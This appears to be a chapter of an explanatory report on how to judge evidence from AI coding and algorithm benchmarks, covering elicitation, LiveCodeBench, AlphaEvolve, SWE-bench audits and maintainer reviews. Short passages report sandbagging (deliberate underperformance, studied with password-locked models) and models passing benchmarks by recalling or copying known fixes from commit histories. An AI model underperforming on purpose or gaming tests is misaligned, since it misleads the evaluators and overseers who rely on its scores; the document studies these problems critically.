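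In the example above, suppose a poor harness causes the capable system to fail half the time. A pass still multiplies the odds of capability by 10 (0.50 / 0.05), but a failure only roughly halves them (0.50 / 0.95). With the better harness, a failure would cut the odds to about a nineteenth (0.05 / 0.95). Adding tasks may not help, because one fault in the harness can cause every failure.

People can easily miss an irrelevant demand in a test when they find it trivial. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses a test of analogies that required models to count. A model that counted badly would fail even if it understood the analogy. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that such demands can affect less capable models more, just as they affect younger children more. A needlessly difficult answer format could therefore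 exaggerate the gap between a small model and a large one.

For some language tasks, researchers can compare the probabilities that a model gives to a correct and an incorrect sentence instead of asking it a question. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating these probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. Comparing probabilities works less well for agents, since no single sentence represents a repaired program or a finished investigation.

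The distinction between competence and performance could be used to excuse any failure. An evaluator who suspects that a model is more competent than its score suggests should say which obstacle is lowering the score, remove it and see whether the score rises. A customer who has to use the model with a poor harness is still right to care about how it performs with that harness.

### Checks for a low score

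Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a system's best work. A simple improvement is to make the answers readable to the grader. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examined harnesses built to help a weaker model and found that nearly all of them enforced the answer format, which keeps the model from losing marks for malformed answers. Evaluators can also raise the limits on time and tokens until the score stops rising.

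A score that stops rising under one elicitation method might still rise under another. The UK's AI Security Institute describes these methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. Few reports give readers enough information to judge how much effort went into elicitation. Angulo and colleagues found elicitation budgets in 13% of the 41 documents they audited, though this figure is rough because their two coders agreed poorly.

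Poor elicitation matters more when readers treat one result as a limit on AI in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they studied drew conclusions about "AI" rather than particular models. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers with an index score and a stated test date, so the larger estimate depends partly on how they filled in missing dates. They did not rerun the tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

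Some tasks are broken and cannot be solved. Shao and colleagues found an AutoLab task in which inconsistent settings could force a score of zero no matter what the agent did. Designers can catch many such faults by checking that a known correct solution passes.

Developers train models to decline some dangerous requests, and a refused task usually scores zero even if the model could have done it. Evaluators should count refusals separately from failed attempts and, if the claim is about underlying ability, test a version of the model without the restriction. If the claim is about what ordinary customers can get from the product, refusals should count as failures.

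A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two ways to study this: instructing a model to do badly, or training it to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. Further training on a small number of correct answers can recover the hidden ability.

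If a few examples raise the score sharply, the model probably already had the ability, but it might have learned it from the examples. Giving the same examples to a similar model that lacks the ability would help show which happened. If the score does not rise, the model may still be sandbagging, because a model that underperforms on its own may respond differently from one that researchers instructed or trained to underperform.

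## What would show that a model can generate algorithms?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that solves every case of a problem. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, finds the shortest route between two points in any road network. A developer who says that a model "can generate algorithms" could be making any of four claims:

1. It can recall an algorithm that people already know.
2. It can turn a description of an algorithm into a working program.
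3. It can devise an algorithm for a problem it has not seen.
4. It can discover an algorithm that is better than any known one.

A correct program for finding shortest routes doesn't show how the model produced it. The model may have reproduced memorized code, followed a description of the method or worked out the method from scratch, and the program could look the same in each case.

### What hidden tests check

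HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, was for years the usual test of whether models can write programs. It gives a model a description of a short Python function and runs the model's code on inputs not shown in the prompt. The benchmark no longer separates the best models. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, already solved 92% of HumanEval's problems in one attempt.

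Hidden tests show only that a program is right on the inputs they contain. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. A program that sorts the list in ascending order and returns the second-to-last number correctly gives 5 for 3, 8, 5. For 3, 8, 5, 8, it returns 8 instead of 5, but it will still pass if no test repeats the largest number. EvalPlus strengthens HumanEval by adding 80 times more test inputs, according to CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results. The extra inputs catch more wrong programs, but they cannot show whether the model remembered a correct one.

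Tests with small inputs also fail to distinguish fast algorithms from slow ones. Zheng and colleagues describe a contest problem about two strings of 0s and 1s, each up to a million digits long. The program has three seconds to find the smallest number of digits to change in the shorter string so that it appears somewhere in the longer one. If the shorter string has half a million digits and the longer one has a million, trying every position takes about 2.5 × 10¹¹ comparisons. The intended solution uses the fast Fourier transform and takes roughly 3 × 10⁷ steps, up to a constant factor. On strings of 20 digits, both programs would finish almost instantly.

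A time limit helps, but the slow method might still finish within three seconds. A processor can compare 64 digits at once, which cuts the work to about 4 billion steps. Timing the program on several input sizes is more informative. When both strings double in length, the slow method takes about four times as long, however it compares digits, while the fast one takes a little over twice as long.

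### Suppressing the remembered answer

The most direct test of whether a model can devise a known algorithm would be to train it on data that never mention the algorithm, but this would be very expensive. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used a cheaper method, unlearning, which is further training that suppresses particular knowledge. They applied it to 20 classic algorithms in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model then had to solve programming problems with time limits set to require the suppressed algorithm. It could run code and received feedback after failed attempts.

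The researchers gave either no hint, a general hint about the approach or a step-by-step description. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Attempts without a hint test whether a model can devise an algorithm, while attempts with a full description mostly test whether it can implement one. Gemma, for example, never recovered Strassen's algorithm, a fast way to multiply matrices, without a hint, but it wrote a working version in 88.3% of attempts when given the steps. Nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model without a hint.

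Unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm, which would make the models look more inventive than they are, or suppress related ideas needed to reinvent it, which would make the models look less inventive than they are. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models' knowledge intact and only stopped them from writing the algorithm's name. Success fell by 19 to 39%, which the researchers take as a sign that the models relied on memory. Some of the drop could come from the interruption itself, and blocking equally common but unrelated words would show how much. All three unlearned models were far smaller than the leading ones, so these results are weak evidence about what the best models can devise.

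The step-by-step condition has a similar weakness when used to test implementation, because a model may recognise the description and reproduce code it has seen. An evaluator can check for this by changing one step so that the familiar code gives the wrong answer. A model that follows the description will change its program to match.

### Problems newer than the model

Evaluators can do without unlearning by using problems published after a model's training data ended. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contest sites and records their dates, so an evaluator can score a model on only the newer ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* page gives a total of 1,055 problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses 454 of them, dated from August 2024 to May 2025.

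The dates are useful only while the problems are newer than the model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page on 1 September 2026, at 90.52%. The newest problems dated from 2025, so a recent model could have trained on them and their published solutions. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores have saturated. This score is good evidence that the model can write correct Python programs for contest problems, but it does not show that the model devised the algorithms.

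LiveCodeBench Pro collects harder problems while contests are still running, before solutions appear online. It sorts them by a chess-style rating, under which a contestant with the same rating as a problem has a 50% chance of solving it. Problems rated up to 2,000 are Easy, those up to 3,000 are Medium and the rest are Hard. In June 2025, Zheng and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best on Medium problems, scoring 53.5%, and that no model solved any Hard problem.

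Scores have since risen. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, September 2026) reported LiveCodeBench Pro scores for two open models, 83.8% for GLM 5.2 and 78.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Readers need to check which problems a score covers, since *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, reports only the Easy and Medium tiers.

The two benchmarks can also rank models in opposite orders. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Ficek and colleagues report 83.8% for GLM 5.2 and 66.4% for gpt-oss-120b. On LiveCodeBench, Vals AI reports 69.5% for GLM 5.2 and 83.2% for gpt-oss-120b. If both benchmarks measure the ability to solve contest problems, something else, such as the harness or the limit on how long a model may reason, must affect at least one of these results.

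A new problem does not always need a new algorithm, either. Zheng and colleagues had olympiad medallists label each problem by the kind of thinking it requires. The string problem above is "knowledge-heavy", because anyone who knows the Fourier technique has most of the solution. In one "observation-heavy" problem, two players take turns repainting a row of coloured cells, and the program has to determine who wins. A contestant can solve short rows by brute force, notice that the results eventually repeat every 34 cells, and then write a program of about twenty lines.

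The models of early 2025 did much worse on observation-heavy problems. Most of their ratings on game theory, for example, were below 1,500. High scores on observation-heavy problems would be better evidence that a model can generate algorithms than a high overall score, which a model can earn partly by combining standard techniques.

### Five problems out of 15

The hardest problems are also the fewest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the Hard problems from the third quarter of 2025. According to a reader's comment below the post, GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each.

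If the 15 problems are a random sample of similar problems, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's success rate runs from about 15% to 58% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). For a model that solved one problem, it runs from about 1% to 30%. If GPT-5.2 and one of the earlier models were equally good, their six combined successes would still split five to one or more unevenly about 17% of the time. Narrowing GPT-5.2's interval to about ten points on either side would take roughly 85 problems.

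The Institute had asked experts to forecast the best score on Hard problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, so the Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecasting question will resolve at 33% or higher even if models do worse on later sets, so a lucky result on one set could decide it. Results from a later contest nevertheless suggest the Institute was right about the speed of progress.

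### A live olympiad

Testing a model on contest problems before they become public gives the best protection against remembered solutions. Ficek and colleagues did this with the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Their system, based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 535.4 out of 600 points. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12.

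The system had the same time as the contestants, no internet access and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem, but it used up to 760 GPUs (specialised AI chips). For each problem, it generated 200 candidate programs in each of four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth, and submitted ten per round. It used the scores from earlier submissions to guide the next round. On the previous year's problems, this search raised an earlier version's average score from 304 points with one attempt per problem to 502 after five rounds.

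The result is strong evidence that the whole system can produce algorithms for new olympiad problems, but weaker evidence that the model can devise them in one attempt. The IOI also gives partial credit for programs that handle only smaller or simpler inputs, so a high total does not mean that every algorithm was fast enough for the full problem. The comparison with the best human is less certain than the gold medal, because five later runs with a simpler version of the search scored between 495.0 and 545.8, and the lowest was below the top contestant's score. The original run was also unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

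Multiple attempts complicate other contest results too. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that Seed 2.0 Pro solved 73.02% of the problems from five university contests held in late 2025, with up to eight attempts at each. Its average success rate on a single attempt could be from 15% to 73%, depending on how success varies between problems.

### A published sorting network

A task that calls for a discovery can still reward recall. In the audit described in section 5, Shao and colleagues examined an AutoLab task in which an agent must find a sorting network for 16 inputs with as few comparators as possible. A comparator swaps the items at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. The task's data mention a publicly documented network with 60 comparators. The agent submitted that network and received full credit, although the record of its run contains no independent search.

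Anyone can prove that a 16-input sorting network works by testing it on all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists of 0s and 1s. A network that sorts all of these will sort every other list as well, so there is no need to test the roughly 2 × 10¹³ orders in which 16 different items can appear.

This proof doesn't show that 60 is the minimum. Shao and colleagues call the network optimal, but proving that would require ruling out every network with 59 comparators. A simple counting argument rules out only networks with fewer than 45. Each comparator has two possible outcomes, and the network has to distinguish all 16! orders, so it needs at least log₂(16!) ≈ 44.3 comparators.

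Like the looked-up network in section 5, this result shows that the agent can supply a network, but not that it can discover one. Shao and colleagues recommend using a new or unpublished problem and withholding the best known answer. For example, the task could forbid comparators between certain positions so that the published network no longer qualifies.

Another AutoLab task, which asks for a fast program to match records from two tables, had a similar weakness. The agent could have returned the expected results from existing files without matching any records. It wrote a program that did the matching instead, so its score is still evidence that it can implement an algorithm.

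### AlphaEvolve and the search for better algorithms

The best-known evidence for discovery comes from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a loop in which a language model modifies some of the better programs found so far and an evaluator scores the new versions. The loop can succeed even if most of the model's suggestions are useless, as long as the evaluator scores the good ones higher.

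AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices that needs 48 multiplications of individual numbers and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64, and Strassen's algorithm, applied twice, needs 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that if one applies AlphaEvolve's method repeatedly to large *N* × *N* matrices, the running time grows as about *N*^2.792. For Strassen's algorithm, the exponent is about 2.807. AlphaEvolve's method was a record for 4 × 4 matrices, but mathematicians already knew methods with lower exponents for large matrices, although these are impractical.

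AlphaEvolve worked on 54 matrix sizes, matching the best known result for 38 and improving on it for 14. The 38 matches are weak evidence of discovery because the model may have seen the published methods in training. Memory is a much less likely explanation for the 14 improvements, provided that nobody had already published equally good methods. The evidence therefore has to include a literature search, which can be difficult because older papers may describe the same problem in different terms.

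#### Checking the result

A discovery also needs a stricter check than a contest program. Multiplying out the formulas of a matrix multiplication method can confirm that they give the right product for all matrices. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) presents a harder case. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve an optimisation program that calculates an upper bound on the best possible exponent. Small rounding errors could make a false bound look valid, so the researchers converted the final solution to exact fractions and rounded each logarithm in the safe direction. Outsiders would need the solution and the verification code to repeat the check, and the researchers were still preparing to release both.

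#### Who or what made the discovery?

A valid result can depend heavily on human work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies the instructions, the starting program and the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The evidence therefore better supports a claim about experts using AlphaEvolve on problems for which they can write a reliable evaluator than a claim about the language model alone.

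In the work on the exponent, a better bound could come from better code or simply from a longer search. Each new version of the program ran for about five hours on one GPU, so 200 versions would take 1,000 GPU-hours, and each version started from the best solution its predecessor had found. Running the original program for the same total time, starting each run from the best solution it had found so far, would help separate these explanations.

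To test whether the language model matters, a researcher could replace its suggestions with random changes, or ask it for independent solutions without the evolutionary process, keeping the evaluator and computing budget the same. If random changes worked as well, the evaluator and computing power would explain the results. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) cites the successes of AlphaEvolve and similar systems as a reason to use the same approach to build grids of 0s and 1s that avoid certain patterns. Those successes justify trying the approach, but the comparison is still needed, especially since searches that find nothing are less likely to be published.

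### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | Correctness on unseen inputs | Running time as inputs grow | Proof | Novelty | Rival explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls a known algorithm | Following the model's description gives the right results | The description has the known algorithm's growth rate | The published proof is enough if the description matches | None needed | The prompt or a web search supplied the algorithm |
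| Implements a description | The program passes hidden tests, including unusual cases | Measured growth matches the described method | Useful where errors are costly | None needed | The model remembered the code; change a step in the description |
| Devises an algorithm for an unseen problem | Programs pass thorough tests on many new problems | Programs meet time limits on the largest inputs, and measured growth agrees | An argument that the method works for every input | New to the model, though people may know it | A leaked solution, a standard technique, or feedback from many submissions |
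| Discovers a better algorithm | An exact or exhaustive check where possible | Better than the best known method, if speed is the claim | Needed for correctness and for any claim that no better algorithm exists | A literature search and review by specialists | Human choices or a long search; give simpler methods the same evaluator and budget |

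## What would show that a model can repair bugs in a repository?

A bug fix has to work inside code that other people wrote, without breaking anything their users rely on, whereas a contest program only has to work by itself. SWE-bench became the usual test of bug fixing because software projects keep records of their bugs and the fixes they accepted.

### How an issue becomes a task

SWE-bench tasks come from issues that projects closed by accepting a pull request, a proposed code change that maintainers review before merging it into the main code. The model gets the issue and the old code (section 1), but not the tests that came with the fix.

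The grader runs two groups of tests on the model's patch. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code, check that the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests, which already pass on the old code, check that existing behaviour still works. The patch has to pass every test in both groups.

In one task that OpenAI describes, Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The real fix corrected two username checkers, one for basic Latin letters and one for a wider range of characters. Suppose a fail-to-pass test enters "anna" plus a line break and expects Django to reject it. A patch that rejects every username would pass this test, but it would fail a pass-to-pass test that enters plain "anna". But if the hidden tests covered only one checker, a patch that corrected only that checker would pass them all and leave the bug in the other.

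### What the tests leave out

Engineers usually start by reproducing a bug, because the report can be mistaken or out of date. Changing code without this check would waste maintainers' time, but an agent never loses points for it on SWE-bench, because every task has something left to fix. In Mehta's experiment with bugs that were already fixed (section 3), the models edited correct code in 60 to 90% of runs. Only GPT-5 left the code alone with any frequency, in 40% of its runs.

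Engineers can also ask what an unclear report means, but the model has only the text of the issue, and many of the original issues were too vague to grade fairly. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a smaller set of tasks as a more reliable test. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Removing vague issues makes the grading fairer because a model no longer fails for guessing wrongly, but working out what the user wanted is part of the job, and the test now leaves it out. In Messick's terms, OpenAI reduced construct-irrelevant variance but increased construct underrepresentation.

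SWE-bench's tests don't measure whether other programmers will understand the patch. A patch that copies the same ten lines into five places gets the same score as a tidy one if both behave correctly. SWE-bench also has no code review. A human contributor would usually add a test for the bug, receive comments and revise the patch, while the benchmark grades the model's first submission.

Some tasks are feature requests rather than bugs (section 1). OpenAI describes the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, as coming from the history of feature changes. According to Berndt and colleagues, its data include labels that distinguish bug fixes from enhancements. An evaluator making a claim about bugs could therefore report the score on bug fixes separately.

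### Tests that reject correct patches

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

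In about 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details that were not in the issue. One issue is a request for a diagram tool in the Pylint project to show type information. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. In about 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. For example, one fix to SymPy, a mathematics library, resolved three issues. The model receives only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

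The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. As a share of all 500 tasks, the flawed ones make up

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 tasks, and 82 / 500 = 16.4%

The engineers did not review the other 362 tasks, so the true share could be higher. Even 16.4% is well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain of Epoch AI had estimated in 2025, partly because maintainers had merged the fix for every task. A merge is evidence that the fix was good, but not that the tests would accept other good fixes.

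If the other 418 tasks are sound, a model that passes all of them and none of the flawed ones scores 83.6%. A higher score means the model passed at least one task with a known flaw. This would suggest that it had information about a requirement missing from the issue, possibly because its training data included the fix.

But a model could honestly score above 83.6%. The engineers judged the 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible, and a model can pass an extremely difficult one honestly, for instance by guessing a function's name from the project's naming habits. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If those are among the 82, a model that solved them and the 418 remaining tasks would score (418 + 31) / 500 = 89.8%.

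A score below 83.6% doesn't rule out inside knowledge, either. A model that scores 80% has passed 400 tasks. If none of them were flawed, it passed 400 of the 418 unflawed tasks, or 95.7%. If 31 were flawed, it passed 369 of the 418, or 88.3%.

### Signs of training on the answers

GPT-5.2's reasoning on one Django task shows how it could pass unfair tests. The tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, so it included one.

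To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. For some tasks, the models reproduced the fix or the exact wording of the issue. Gemini 3 Flash did so for the username bug when GPT-5 gave it only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a comment from the Astropy code word for word.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI says that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but it does not estimate how much this raised overall scores. It nevertheless concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in software development. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody can tell how much of a gain reflects better software development.

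Narrow tests make contamination more damaging. A pass on the Pylint task is better evidence of memory than of skill at repairing code, because a model that remembers the fix will pass, but an engineer who has never seen it will probably choose another function name and fail.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI built it from 1,865 tasks in 41 repositories, and 731 of the tasks are public. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* explains that the public tasks come only from projects with licences such as the GPL, whose conditions on reuse may deter companies from training on the code. People rewrote unclear issues instead of discarding them. The real fixes change an average of 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, according to Scale Labs, compared with about 33 lines in 1.7 files for the original SWE-bench.

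The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken (27.4% of all the tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

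Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so they would have missed any flaws in the other 445. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit in which 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. This range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's estimate also includes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

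A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. By the researcher's count, only 531 tasks are not broken, so at least 56 of those passes came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 did. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

Models may have achieved some of these passes through memorisation and others by copying. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI attached a note about evidence of memorisation to GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code. Evaluators can prevent such copying. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks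 network access and deletes all history later than the issue.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

A third explanation is that some tests check too little. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, this was the problem engineers named most often for 9.4% of the tasks. The figure was 4.1% in the review with AI agents. Reading a test may not reveal what it fails to check, so researchers have also looked for wrong patches directly.

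Yu, Zhu and colleagues (*UTBoost*, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran these tests on the real fix and on patches that had already passed the original tests. If a patch and the real fix gave different results, two of the researchers read both and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. In one task, the model has to make Seaborn, a charting library, fit a curve when some data are missing. The original test removed values from both *x* and *y*. When Yu and colleagues removed them only from *x*, a patch that had passed the original test stopped with an error.

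Researchers found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Coding agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of the patches (15.7%) were wrong. The program that reads the test results also had faults, such as failing to handle results that ran over several lines. Correcting the program exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the two methods found 169 wrong patches.

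The weak tests had little effect on the average score. At the average error rate, an agent that had passed all 26 tasks would lose about four of them, lowering its score by 0.8 points out of 100. But this is a minimum, since GPT-4o's tests would not have revealed every wrong patch. Berndt and colleagues cite another study, by Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), on weaknesses in how SWE-bench checks patches.

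Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, reports a much larger problem in SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the runs it reviewed, counting both correct fixes that were rejected and incorrect fixes that were accepted. This figure applies to the whole benchmark only if those runs were a representative sample.

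### Would maintainers merge the patches?

Passing better tests would still not show that a project's maintainers would accept a patch. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares test results with maintainers' judgements ("PR" is short for pull request). METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, written by five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

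The maintainers reviewed almost only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. A check of 31 failing patches supports this choice, because the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They could accept a patch or request changes, and they gave a main reason for each rejection.

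METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had once merged. They accepted only about 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted / 0.68

If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, the model's adjusted rate is 50%. On average, acceptance rates were 34.9 points below the test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

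The size of the gap is uncertain. METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the human rate, which is based on 32 acceptances out of 47 and would have a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. The adjusted rate of 50% could therefore be from about 43% to 63%. The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, so choosing different projects could have changed the average considerably.

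Whether a rejection counts against the claim that the model repairs bugs depends on the maintainer's reason. Maintainers rejected some patches because the bug was still there or because other code had broken, and these rejections count against that claim. They rejected others for code quality problems, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Those patches may still repair the bug, so their rejection counts only against the claim that maintainers would accept the model's work. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality.

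METR does not claim that the models cannot pass review. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work, and better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The review was also unusual because the maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, METR asked them not to demand new tests, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. All five models are at least a year old, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

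### Can flawed tests still rank models?

A benchmark may give the wrong level of ability and still put models in the right order, and METR says that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks for comparisons. Suppose a share *f* of the tasks is flawed. If a model passes a share *r* of the sound tasks and *g* of the flawed ones, then

score = (1 − *f*)*r* + *fg*

When *g* is the same for every model, the flaws shrink the differences between models but do not change how the models rank. With *f* = 0.30, a 10-point difference on sound tasks becomes a 7-point difference in the score.

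The order can change if *g* differs between models. Suppose model A passes 90% of the sound tasks and 10% of the flawed ones, while model B passes 80% and 50%, perhaps because B has memorized more of the fixes. With 16.4% of the tasks flawed, the known minimum for SWE-bench Verified, A still leads by 76.9% to 75.1%. With 30% flawed, as in SWE-bench Pro, B leads by 71% to 66%. So knowing the share of flawed tasks is not enough to tell whether a ranking is correct.

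The evidence on actual rankings is mixed. When Yu and colleagues corrected the results on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries changed rank, but the top two agents stayed at the top, tied for first place.

METR's results are less reassuring. It estimated how long a task could take a person before each model's success rate fell to 50%, first by the tests and then by the maintainers' decisions:

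| Model | By the tests | By the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet comes first in both columns, but GPT-5 drops from second to joint last. METR considers these estimates unstable because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified take similar amounts of time. The order by maintainers is especially uncertain because it depends on differences of a few minutes.

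The defence works better for large changes over time. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro is a net gain of about 417 tasks. Even if the gains included all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken, at least 168 came from other tasks. Flawed tests cannot explain the whole rise, although contamination could have contributed to it.

METR found only weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate is rising more slowly than test scores. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. For models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the two trends may be the same.

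Repairing the flawed tasks and rerunning both old and new models would better test the ranking and the trend. Outsiders could already recalculate scores without the flawed tasks if they knew which to remove. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published the results of its SWE-bench Pro audit but not its verdict on each task. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to report such audits, along with a second score on the cleaner tasks.

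### DeepSWE

DeepSWE, from Datacurve, avoids several of these problems by not using old pull requests. Its designers wrote 113 new tasks for 91 public repositories in five programming languages. Epoch AI explains that the designers never submitted the tasks or their solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have trained on them. Agents have no internet access. The designers also wrote the tests by hand. These tests check what the software does rather than how the patch is written, so a patch should not fail because of a function's name.

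DeepSWE's tasks come from so many repositories that they are more independent than those in SWE-bench Verified, where one project supplies nearly half. But with only 113 tasks, its scores are imprecise. GPT-5.5 led the early results with 70%, which has a standard error of about 4.3 points. Its 16-point lead over the next model is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference between their scores, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

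Datacurve's Serena Ge argues that the wide gaps between models on DeepSWE match what developers experience in their daily work. Wide gaps help rank models, but they could also arise if some models handled the harness badly. To support Ge's argument, someone would have to compare the scores with developers' results on their own projects.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page reports a Rasch model, a simple form of the item response theory in section 2, fitted to 36,289 results from 68 systems. The model gives each system one ability value and each task one difficulty value. The lab held back a fifth of the results to test it. Given a random pass and a random failure from those results, the model predicted a higher chance of success for the pass about 84.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Systems that do well on some DeepSWE tasks therefore tend to do well on others. This makes the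 score a useful summary of performance on DeepSWE, but the result does not show what ability is behind that performance.

The ability DeepSWE measures may not be bug repair. Berndt and colleagues describe its tasks as long implementation tasks, with larger code changes and comparatively short descriptions. A model could be good at adding a function from a description but bad at finding out why an existing one occasionally returns the wrong answer. Tests of behaviour also don't measure whether the code is easy to maintain.

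### FrontierCode

FrontierCode comes closer to measuring what maintainers want. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what would make a patch mergeable. Berndt and colleagues count 150 tasks from 36 repositories, with criteria that include test quality, staying within the task's scope and following the project's conventions.

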